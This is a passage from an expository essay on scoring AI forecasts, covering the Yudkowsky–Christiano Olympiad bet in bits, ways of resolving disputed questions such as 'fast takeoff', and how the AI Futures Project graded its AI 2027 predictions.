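Yudkowsky had said the probability of a gold medal was "at least" 16%. Christiano invited him to name a higher number, which would have given Yudkowsky more credit if there was a gold medal and a larger penalty if there wasn't. After emailing him, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

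| Result | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

The bet was unlikely to reveal much. By his own probabilities, Yudkowsky expected to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. Christiano expected to gain about 0.04. At that rate, each would have needed 20 to 25 similar bets to expect a one-bit lead.

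Christiano would have preferred a larger set of bets. He had earlier imagined eight independent bets, each on an event that he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of the events happened, Christiano would lead by (0.96/0.88)⁸, or 2 to 1. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky would lead by about 1.6 to 1.

Christiano first explained the one bit in terms of a mixture of experts, which is a weighted average of several people's forecasts. After each result, each expert's weight is multiplied by the probability that expert gave to what happened. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had started with equal weights, Yudkowsky's would now be twice Christiano's. One reader translated this into money. If each man starts with 1,000 units and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, a gold medal leaves Christiano with 667 and Yudkowsky with 1,333.

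Another reader objected that this reweighting was far too large, since neither man had put much effort into the question. The reader would have multiplied Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05 after a gold medal, and Christiano's by about 1.005 otherwise. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model of AI is right. He moved the advice about weights to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much.

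We can work out how little the objector trusted the bet as a test of the two models. Suppose there is a chance *s* that the forecasts reflect the men's models of AI, and that otherwise both models imply the same 12% chance of gold. The likelihood ratio between the models after a gold medal is then

(12 + 4*s*) / (12 − 4*s*)

This equals 1.05 when *s* is about 7%. With the same *s*, the ratio if no AI wins gold is about 1.007, close to the reader's other number. Someone who thinks there was an even chance that the forecasts reflected the models would get a ratio of 1.4, or about half a bit. The full bit is correct for comparing the two forecasts, but few people care about the forecasts themselves.

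### Updates declared in advance

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. He didn't define "hard takeoff" in the post, but he had also given a 30% probability to a fast takeoff as defined by his test of world output.

His odds on a hard takeoff would go from 3 to 7 to even. The implied likelihood ratio is therefore

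(0.50 / 0.50) ÷ (0.30 / 0.70) = 7/3

This is 1.22 bits, slightly more than Yudkowsky won from the bet. Together with Christiano's 8% forecast, this ratio implies that he gave an AI a 13.3% chance of winning gold if takeoff was going to be hard, and 5.7% if it was not. To be consistent, he also had to lower his probability of a hard takeoff to about 28% if no AI won gold.

Such a declaration makes it harder to decide afterward that a surprising event was irrelevant. It can also commit the forecaster to a smaller update. Christiano had said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That happened, so by his own rule he should have ended up below 50%.

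In the same post, Christiano explained why a gold medal would be weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth. He had almost no trend to extrapolate, since few people had worked on theorem proving. His claims about smooth progress were mainly about crowded fields in which companies invest heavily, and theorem proving had little economic value. He called the forecast a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

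Christiano had planned a large update toward hard takeoff if AI won gold, because a win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff, rather than gradual growth in model size. This reasoning would make most sense if a small group had built a specialized system in a neglected field. But the winners in 2025 were two of the best-funded AI developers, and they used general-purpose language models. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and METR had estimated the best models' time horizon at about an hour that March, although on mostly software tasks. The way AI won gold is therefore weaker evidence for a hard takeoff than Christiano's advance statement suggests. He could reasonably have updated by less than he planned, as long as he gave a reason of this kind.

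### What other forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or other risks, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. The institute's terms may have differed from those of the bet, so the comparison below is approximate. It also includes a 30% forecast from a LessWrong commenter who replied to Christiano's post, based on "just an intuition".

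| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Credit relative to Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong commenter | 30% | +1.9 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | +1 bit |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | +0.1 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | −1.8 bits |

Christiano lost to Yudkowsky but did about as well as the experts and much better than the superforecasters. The commenter beat Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano, which is a good reason not to rank people's judgment by one question.

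Superforecasters also did worse than experts on three other AI benchmarks in the tournament, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved, including ones about climate technology and nuclear weapons. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. The resolved questions are therefore weak evidence about whose long-term views to trust, and the Olympiad result alone is even weaker evidence.

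### Betting on growth before the end of the world

A bet on Christiano's four-year doubling of world output would have tested a much larger disagreement. But in their recorded conversation, Christiano told Yudkowsky that such a bet "can't resolve in your favor until the end of days". Yudkowsky asked whether anything that sounded like his forecast would be observable earlier. He said that in some scenarios it might be slightly useful for Christiano to declare him right six months before the end. Christiano answered that he cared a lot about those six months, though he thought the situation would probably be clear by then without a bet.

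Christiano later offered more exact terms. He gave at least a 25% chance to four consecutive years before 2045 in which the world economy grows by more than 10% a year, provided that both men think automation is the cause. (Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, so this is easier to reach than a doubling.) Yudkowsky would win early if it became clear that no time was left for four such years, for example if growth jumped from under 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano called it unsatisfying to pay only shortly before the end, on somewhat arbitrary conditions. A later deadline would raise his probability but make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

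One solution is to pay the person who expects disaster in advance, as in the offer of $1,000 now for $2,000 at the end of 2034. The same design could work for growth. Christiano gives Yudkowsky $1 now. If a four-year doubling comes before any one-year doubling, Yudkowsky pays back $*m*, adjusted for investment returns. If the world ends first, he has already had the use of the money. Let *c* and *y* be the probabilities that Christiano and Yudkowsky give to the four-year doubling coming first. Ignoring the risk of default, both expect to gain if

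1/*c* < *m* < 1/*y*

If *c* is 70% and *y* is 5%, any repayment between $1.43 and $20 suits them both.

Christiano would have to trust Yudkowsky to repay him, perhaps decades later. The bet also doesn't distinguish a sudden takeoff from no takeoff. If world growth stays at 3% forever, Yudkowsky keeps the dollar even though nothing he predicted has happened.

Slow payment is a problem for ordinary bets too. One trader in the Olympiad market thought its price was clearly wrong but didn't want to lock up money for years. Someone replied by proposing side markets on what the price would be at some earlier date. Such a market on economic growth could pay Yudkowsky before the end, but it would reward him for predicting other people's opinions.

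Advance payment also works only for money. Nobody should trust a forecaster more today because of an event that may happen later, so Yudkowsky can gain credit before takeoff only from earlier events that are more likely if his view is right.

In 2021 he suggested one such event, that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world economy sped up much. Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave a 40% chance that a proof would come before the end of the world if the end was about five years away, and 65% if it was further off. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, with growth still far below 7%. If we treat these as forecasts of the same event, Yudkowsky scores 0.26 to 0.96 bits more than Christiano. But they never made the bet, and Christiano said at the time that such a proof would not surprise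 him much.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Matt Schwartz won $200 from Daniel Litt. Schwartz had bet at even odds in December 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026. We can't convert his win into bits because neither of them had to state a probability.

Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky as reacting that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky had been less sure, suspecting that AI might prove it while large algorithmic gaps still separated AI from AGI. Unlike Christiano with the Olympiad, he had not said how much a proof would change his views.

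## How can a question be resolved when its terms are in dispute?

The Olympiad bet was settled without dispute because Christiano, who had lost it, ruled on it himself. Few takeoff questions are likely to be settled that way. If Ana says that takeoff was fast and Ben says it was slow, someone must choose between them or find a way to score both without choosing. Several of the methods for doing this also change what a forecaster should report.

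| Method | How it works | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | A judge applies the written criteria | Careful drafting | The ruling contradicts what everyone meant |
| Intent | A judge applies what people reasonably meant | Trust in the judge | People meant different things |
| Named judge | One person decides | Little | Forecasters study the judge instead of AI |
| Annulment | Nobody gets a score | Wasted forecasts | Forecasts cover only the clear outcomes |
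| Fractional resolution | A judge picks a number from 0 to 1 | Little | Different beliefs produce the same forecast |
| Poll | A vote decides | Little | The vote measures opinion, and voters may have bets |
| Panel | Many graders rate each claim | Many hours of work | Another panel gives other grades |
| Several definitions | Forecasters answer a separate question for each | More drafting and forecasting | The choice of weights decides the winner |

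### The letter or the intent

Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can. It does this for fairness, because if two careful readers understand a question differently and a judge later adopts one reading, the person who read it the other way may get a poor score through no fault of their own. Metaculus sometimes clarifies a question while it is open, but is reluctant to change the meaning once many people have forecast.

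A question's wording can also fail to match its intent. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a contract on North Korean missile launches that depended on reports from the US Department of Defense. The Department was a sensible source, but in one case the contract's wording diverged from its intent. The exchange responded that traders were obligated to know the rules before placing an order.

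Wording can also be too loose. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, traders disagreed over whether Ukraine's president would "wear a suit" before July. According to Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions*, the market never defined a suit, so nobody knew whether any formal-looking outfit would count. More detail would have helped, but each added condition can also make the criteria differ from the headline question, as the Atari game requirement did for "weakly general AI".

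Some judges promise to follow a question's intent. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Mowshowitz says that if the wording doesn't cover what happened, he will choose the resolution that upholds the spirit of the question and that traders could reasonably have expected. A sensible compromise is to use intent only to choose between readings of unclear wording.

Looking for the bettors' common intent works better for the suit than for takeoff. Most people who bet on the suit had roughly the same garment in mind, but those who bet on a "fast takeoff" may have meant Bostrom's definition by elapsed time, Christiano's test or a sudden jump in ability, so a judge may not find a common intent.

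### Choosing a judge

*Systematizing Epistemics* compares the problem to lawmaking. A legislature can leave a law ambiguous if it trusts judges to clarify it later, but people will be uncertain what the law allows until they do. If it trusts regulators, it can instead have them write detailed rules in advance.

Having a judge for a small bet takes almost no effort, because the judge usually has nothing to do. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the two bettors named Mowshowitz as the judge in case they couldn't agree.

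Large platforms need more rules. Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells authors to leave rulings to Metaculus staff (although the platform's question on weakly general AI leaves disputes to the question's author and two experts). Metaculus also rejects any question that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. For questions it thinks could be among the top 1% in impact, Metaculus can appoint a "Resolution Council", a person or group with authority to pick the answer that best fits the criteria.

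On Manifold, whoever creates a market usually resolves it. One market is about whether Metaculus's strong AGI question is too weak. Its creator will resolve it as no if he feels comfortable calling the AI that meets the question's criteria an AGI, and as yes if calling it that seems absurd. For cases in between, he may cancel the market or average the opinions of a couple of AI safety researchers he likes. Traders on that market are therefore forecasting his judgment. If a creator disappears, Manifold allows certain other people to resolve the market when the answer is obvious, but that doesn't help when people dispute whether an AI is an AGI.

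Language models could make rulings much cheaper. In 2026, the developers of the AI system that vets draft questions also used AI to resolve the questions, and estimated that about 95% of the rulings were correct. They estimated that 96% of the system's questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus.

Even rare errors affect what people should report. Suppose a resolver gets each answer wrong with probability *e*, and a forecaster believes the event has probability *q*. The chance of a "yes" ruling is then

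*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*

If 5% of resolutions are wrong, someone who is 99% sure of an event should report only 94%. The 95% accuracy figure comes from questions that the system wrote to be clear, so it is not evidence that a language model could rule well on whether some other model is AGI. If both models come from the same company, the losing forecasters will have an obvious reason to complain of bias.

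### What annulment does to a forecast

Metaculus has two ways to leave a question unscored. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. A dispute over whether o3 was AGI would call for annulment, since people mostly agree about what o3 can do.

Let *y* be the probability of a clear yes and *n* the probability of a clear no. The remaining probability belongs to annulment, which adds nothing to the score. The expected logarithmic score is

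*y* log *p* + *n* log(1 − *p*)

and it is highest when

*p* = *y* / (*y* + *n*)

Every forecast is therefore conditional on a clear outcome. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a clearly fast takeoff, a 20% chance of a clearly slow one and a 60% chance of an unclear one should report a 50% chance of a fast takeoff. A policymaker who reads this as an even chance that a fast takeoff will happen has misunderstood it.

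The distortion gets worse if one side's outcomes are harder to score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a sudden takeoff that kills everyone, 10% to a sudden takeoff that people survive, and 30% to a gradual one. Nobody will be left to score the forecast in the first case, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a 25% chance (10/40) of sudden takeoff, despite believing the chance is 70%.

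In the extreme case, a question cannot resolve as no. For example, a question might ask whether some company secretly built AGI before 2027. The platform resolves it as yes if proof comes out and annuls it otherwise. Then *n* is zero, and the best report is 100%, however unlikely the event is. Metaculus warns question writers about this kind of imbalance.

Annulment also encourages traders to exploit ambiguity. A comment on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* describes a trader who notices an ambiguity and, instead of asking about it, bets on the side with the higher payoff. If the ruling goes the other way, the trader can point to the ambiguity and demand a cancellation. Manifold later said it would generally stop creators from canceling markets, because traders had been cashing out profits that a cancellation then clawed back.

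If the question is annulled, Ana and Ben get zero bits of credit. That is correct if they only seemed to disagree because they understood "AGI" differently. But if they really expected different things from AI, annulment discards what they could have learned.

### Fractional resolution

Manifold also lets creators resolve a market to a probability instead of yes or no. Call this ruling *r*, where 0 is a plain no and 1 a plain yes. The logarithmic score becomes

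*r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)

The forecaster doesn't know *r* beforehand. If *m* is the forecaster's expected value of *r*, the expected score is *m* log *p* + (1 − *m*) log(1 − *p*). Its derivative is proportional to *m*/*p* − (1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* equals *m*, so the best report is the expected ruling.

When *r* can only be 0 or 1, and the judge makes no mistakes, the expected ruling is the probability of the event. Otherwise it combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about the judge. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance of AI that can do most professional work, which any judge would call AGI, and a 50% chance of nothing notable. Ben is certain that there will be something like o3 but nothing better, and that the judge will rule 0.5 on it. Both report 50%, so they will get the same score whatever happens, even though they disagree about almost everything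 that AI will be able to do.

A ruling of one half isn't neutral either. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 40% chance and Ben gives it 10%. If the judge rules *r*, Ana's score exceeds Ben's by 2*r* − 0.58(1 − *r*) bits. She leads by 0.71 bits at *r* = 0.5, and Ben comes out ahead only if *r* is below about 0.23.

When Mowshowitz can't resolve a market in any other way, his rules have him resolve it to the market price, excluding manipulation, if he finds that price reasonable. Without that last condition, the rule would be circular. If everyone expected a market to resolve to its own price, any price would be correct as long as others were paying it, whether 20% or 70%.

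### Polls and "general consensus"

One Manifold market on takeoff speed uses polls instead of judges. Each month Manifold users vote on whether "weak AGI" exists, and from September 2024 they were also to vote on "weak superintelligence". The polls leave both terms undefined, except that the AI need not manipulate the physical world. The market resolves as no if seven months or more pass between the first month in which most voters say weak AGI exists and the first in which most say weak superintelligence does. Otherwise it resolves as yes.

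Anyone can count votes, so this market passes the clairvoyance test. But the votes measure opinion, so the result can depend on how quickly opinion changes, even if the AI is exactly the same. Suppose support for "superintelligence exists" is always 15 percentage points behind support for "AGI exists". If both rise by 3 points a month, the two majorities are five months apart and takeoff counts as fast. If both rise by 2 points a month, the majorities are seven and a half months apart and takeoff does not count as fast.

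The clock could also start by chance. If 46% of users think AGI exists and a fresh random sample of 100 votes each month, the yes side wins about 18% of the time. Over four months, it is more likely than not to win at least once, which would start the clock even though only a minority of users think AGI exists. Traders can also vote, so anyone with a large bet has a reason to recruit friends to vote the same way.

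Polymarket also settles disputes by a vote among holders of UMA, a digital token. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* reports that when a market already trades near 99.8%, voters may resolve it early. This is efficient, but the price can then influence the ruling it is supposed to predict.

Another market relies on experts. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast takeoff as one in which both superintelligence and disruptive change follow within six months of AGI. An AI counts as AGI if the "general consensus among experts" is that it meets their criteria. The rules don't name the experts, specify how many must agree, or define superintelligence.

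The rules are also inconsistent. One clause requires a superintelligence to cause the disruptive change, while a later one accepts change due to AGI. One or two items from a list are enough to count as disruptive change, and the list includes solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, which AI now produces by the hundred. If experts came to accept Brockman's date for AGI and Musk's date for superintelligence, the market would resolve under the looser clause to a fast takeoff before 2027, even though most people would not have noticed one. Traders had put the chance of that outcome at 8%.

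### What happened when volunteers graded Kurzweil

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book with many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked volunteers to grade them, and *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports the results.

Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine of the eighteen volunteers delivered, making 531 assessments on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Each grader assessed the statements in a different random order. Armstrong's instructions, which *Assessing Kurzweil* prints in full, allowed Kurzweil two extra years but no benefit of the doubt. Graders had to decide what someone in 1999 would have understood by a word like "routinely". A statement counted as a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited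 from it.

These graders called 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a separate group of volunteers, who worked through a site called Youtopia with nearly the same instructions, the figures were 30% and 57%. In his own assessments, Kurzweil counted 102 out of 108 predictions correct (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements, 34 graders and 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

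The graders agreed only moderately. If we number the scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of a statement's grades averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if all the graders agreed and 2 if half chose "true" and half "false". All the graders agreed on just five statements, which they called false. They disagreed most about the claim that computation is "everywhere", so that it is "rarely an issue" if a student doesn't have a computer. The standard deviation for that claim was 1.7.

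With about 29 grades per statement, chance differences between graders mostly cancel out in the average. But a statement that half the graders call true and half call false gets the same average as one that nobody can decide. A larger panel also doesn't remove a bias that its members share. One reader of the 2013 results suggested that graders may not know how common the newest technology has become, and that Kurzweil may think it is more common than it is.

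A panel must also agree on what counts as one claim. Armstrong's list split a forecast by Kurzweil into two statements, that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel and that local roads are still mostly conventional. A grader marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though the only bold part of the forecast had failed. Conversely, when four statements all depend on one technology that never arrives, a single mistake can count as four.

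The panel was still useful because two groups of strangers put Kurzweil's accuracy between 30% and 42%, and either group's figure is far below his own figures.

### Near misses and bad timing

Tetlock had faced the same complaints on a larger scale. Tetlock and colleagues report that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He found that "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

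Experts whose forecasts were wrong rarely conceded. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven defenses that Tetlock found them using. Some said the event almost happened, or that it would still happen and only the timing was off. Others blamed an unlikely outside shock, bad luck, a logically flawed test or the hopeless unpredictability of politics. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry.

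Tetlock tested these defenses by adjusting the scores to see whether the result would change. Hedgehogs and foxes disputed what had happened about equally often, so correcting for these disputes didn't help the hedgehogs catch up. Allowing for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups. Partial credit for near misses favored the hedgehogs, who had more misses, but it closed the gap only when Tetlock made the adjustment implausibly large.

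Fractional resolution lets a judge give partial credit for a near miss by setting *r*, the fraction of the event treated as having happened. Suppose one forecaster gave an event 80%, a rival gave it 20%, and it narrowly failed to happen. With *r* at 0, the rival leads by 2 bits on the logarithmic score. Setting *r* at 0.3 cuts the lead to 0.8 bits, and the judge would have to set it at 0.5 to erase the lead.

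A judge who gives credit for near misses must give it to everyone. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts often called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none asked for the same leniency toward rivals. Armstrong announced before grading that he would allow every statement two extra years, and a fair rule on timing in takeoff debates would resemble his.

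Leniency also affects how much people learn. By Bayes' theorem, forecasters who turn out to be wrong should shift toward the other view by an amount that depends on the odds they stated beforehand. Hedgehogs, who used the defenses more, shifted by 19% of that amount, while foxes shifted by 59%.

### Scoring without an agreed outcome

Some methods never ask what happened. They compare each forecaster or grader with other people.

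In reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest for forecasts of catastrophe, an organizer divides forecasters into groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of another group. Suppose Ana reports a 35% chance of a fast takeoff and the other group's median is 30%. Her squared error is 0.0025. The hope is that studying the question carefully is the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude. But if Ana has private reasons to believe the chance is 60% and knows that the others lack them, she should still report about 30% to score well.

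Peer prediction works on reports about something people have already examined. Suppose fast and slow takeoff are initially equally likely, and Ana and Ben each study the evidence separately, with an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion. If Ana concludes "fast", the chance that Ben does too is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The organizer converts Ana's report into a forecast that Ben will say "fast", using 68% if she reports "fast" and 32% if she reports "slow", and scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. If Ben is honest, Ana scores −0.90 on average by being honest and −1.30 by lying.

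However, if the two agree to say "fast" every time, each gets −0.56, which is better than they would get by answering honestly. More elaborate versions of the method reduce the gain from this kind of collusion.

A self-resolving market uses its own later prices as the outcome. Suppose Ana moves the price from 40% to 55%, and the market, which stops at a random time, ends at 70%. Treating 0.7 as *r*, her gain is

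0.7 log₂(0.55/0.40) + 0.3 log₂(0.45/0.60) ≈ 0.20 bits

She earns this for moving the price toward the opinion of a later trader, who may have known more. The random stop makes it harder for traders to prepare for the last price.

All of these methods reward agreement with well-informed people, which often means being right. But they use no outside facts to correct forecasters, so if everyone relies on the same misleading benchmark, everyone agrees and scores well. The methods also reward using the most common definition. If most forecasters take "fast" to mean "soon", a forecaster who uses Christiano's test will lose credit for it.

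### Scoring several definitions together

The remaining method uses several meanings of "fast takeoff". Forecasters give a probability for each one, and the scorer weights and combines the results.

In the invented history described earlier, world output rises by 12% in one year and 100% in the next, AGI takes 18 months to become superintelligence, and ability rises smoothly. Before any of this happens, Ana and Ben make the following forecasts.

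| "Fast takeoff" means | Ana | Ben | Did it happen? | Ana's credit over Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-year doubling of output with no four-year doubling before it | 70% | 30% | Yes | +1.22 bits |
| AGI to superintelligence in under a year | 60% | 20% | No | −1.00 bits |
| A jump in ability worth two years of progress | 30% | 20% | No | −0.19 bits |

Suppose an economist cares most about output and a safety researcher cares most about the time available to react.

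| Who sets the weights | Output | Time | Jump | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 60% | 20% | 20% | Ana, by 0.49 bits |
| Safety researcher | 20% | 60% | 20% | Ben, by 0.39 bits |

With equal weights, Ana leads by 0.01 bits, which is a tie for any practical purpose.

Ana and Ben do best by reporting what they believe on every line, as long as the scorer fixes the weights in advance and none of them is zero. A scorer who chooses the weights afterward can decide who wins. The weights should also add up to one, because the three definitions overlap and simply summing the credits could reward a single good insight three times.

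A report is more informative if it gives the weights at which the winner changes. If the jump keeps its 20%, Ana wins whenever output gets more than about 38% of the weight. Readers can then decide for themselves how much weight output deserves. They may still disagree about whether Ana or Ben won, but they will know they disagree about the importance of output and not about what happened.

### A takeoff question that can be resolved

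Manifold's fast-takeoff market can be fixed because it at least has a start, an end and a length. The main changes are to replace "consensus" with a test and to move "disruptive change" into a separate question. A redraft might read as follows.

*Will AI go from professional to superhuman ability at intellectual work within 183 days?*

- Before the question opens, the organizer seals 300 work projects, 30 in each of ten named fields. Each takes a professional between 20 and 200 hours. A typical professional and a leading expert, whom the organizer chooses in advance, complete every project.
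- The organizer tests the best model from each leading developer every month. Specialists grade the work without knowing who or what produced it.
- Takeoff starts on the day a developer finishes training the first AI whose unaided work is at least as good as the professional's on half of the projects in every field.
- It ends on the day a developer finishes training the first AI whose unaided work is better than both the professional's and the expert's on 90% of the projects in every field.
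- The question resolves as yes if the end comes no more than 183 days after the start, and otherwise as no.
- If no AI trained by the end of 2035 meets the starting standard, the organizer annuls the question. A companion question asks for the probability that one will.
- Three named judges, who may not forecast on the question, settle disputes by majority vote. They follow the text where it is clear and its evident purpose where it is not.

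In every field, the standard for the end of takeoff is higher than for the start, so takeoff can't end before it begins. The dates refer to training, so a developer can't shorten or lengthen takeoff by delaying a release. However, the judges will need to see the developer's records.

The separate question on disruptive change could be whether world output, in the World Bank's constant-price figures, will grow by at least 10% in any calendar year up to the second full year after takeoff starts. As in Yudkowsky and Christiano's version, AI would have to be the clear cause, and the same three judges would decide whether it was.

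The test is expensive. If the average project takes 100 hours, the professionals' versions alone take 30,000 hours of work, or $3 million at $100 an hour, whereas Metaculus normally allows 15 minutes of staff time. Using fewer projects would cost less, but chance would affect the result more.

The redraft covers only intellectual work and one meaning of "fast", so it should be one line in a table like Ana and Ben's. It also can't be used to score a takeoff that leaves nobody to grade the projects. The organizer should ask each forecaster for the probability of that outcome and publish it beside the main forecast. Otherwise, someone who believes a fast takeoff is 70% likely may seem to give it only a 25% chance.

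## How are forecasts with defined milestones graded?

If a forecast specifies which milestones mark the start and end of takeoff, people can check it without first agreeing on what "fast" means. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, has published such forecasts since April 2025 and has graded some of them itself.

The project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI agents are clumsy in 2025, automate most AI research by mid-2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes figures for things like revenue and test scores, so readers can tell early whether events are following it.

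### The milestones

The project's later forecasts use four milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers before giving up the AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two more. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. The fourth milestone is superintelligence, which *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) uses in its usual sense.

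The table shows when the project expected takeoff to start and end. The dates for the December 2025 model come from an article in Japanese, 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

| Forecast | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Full coding automation, March 2027 | Superintelligence, end of 2027 | About 9 months |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder, May 2031 | Superintelligence, July 2034 | 3 years 2 months |
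| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder, 2029 | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated Coder, early 2030s | Superintelligence | About 2 years |
| Update of November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, probably 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, 35–65% likely before 2028 | No single figure |

The last row covers a shorter period than the others because it starts with an AI that can replace researchers, not just programmers, and ends before superintelligence. An author who gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 has median dates for both milestones in 2027. The dates are less than a year apart, but that gap is not directly comparable with the nine months in *AI 2027*.

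The start date also moved back and forth. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By November he and his colleagues all thought an even more capable AI would probably arrive in 2027.

According to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, while others on the team expected slower progress and saw the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one. That would mean they gave events about an 80% chance of moving more slowly than the scenario, so it was not a median forecast for the whole team. Grading the scenario therefore shows how closely events have followed it, but not whether the team's probabilities were good.

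### How the pace is calculated

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. For each measure, the graders asked how fast the world was moving through the scenario's timetable. The calculation amounts to

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time the world took to reach it

A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and 50% means that everything takes twice as long.

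OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. Counted in whole months, the rise took six months instead of two, which is a pace of 33%. But the exact dates matter over such short periods. The end of June is 88 days after publication on April 3, and the start of October is 181 days after it, which gives a pace of 49%. The project's own figure was 44%.

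A score can come close to its predicted level even when progress is much slower than predicted. The scenario has AI improving from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best actual score was 74.5%, which is 88% of the predicted score but only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points of improvement. If the scenario's score rises in a straight line, progress was about 19% of the predicted pace.

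OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The graders thought growth in computing power was mostly on schedule too, although they were very unsure about the largest training run.

### How the average is calculated

The graders estimated that overall, quantitative measures moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They combined the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue and valuation, and then combined the categories. The result ranged from 58% to 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians.

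If the graders had given every prediction equal weight, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. Averaging by category gave a different result because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged (15 × 75% − 7 × 100%) / 8, or 53%. The graders preferred to average by category because they are mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and they can measure AI's abilities directly. This is a good reason, but they gave it after the results were in. Someone who wanted the scenario to look better could have defended 84% by arguing that every prediction should count equally.

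The graders then used the 65% figure to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they also expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

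### What the graders compared events with

The result for a measure can depend heavily on which version of the forecast the grader uses. The project had published a graph of how the time horizon at an 80% success rate would grow if progress matched *AI 2027*, but the graph contained an error. The actual time horizon grew at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected trajectory from the project's April 2025 model. A strict grader would use the published graph, while someone testing the forecasters' reasoning would prefer the corrected trajectory.

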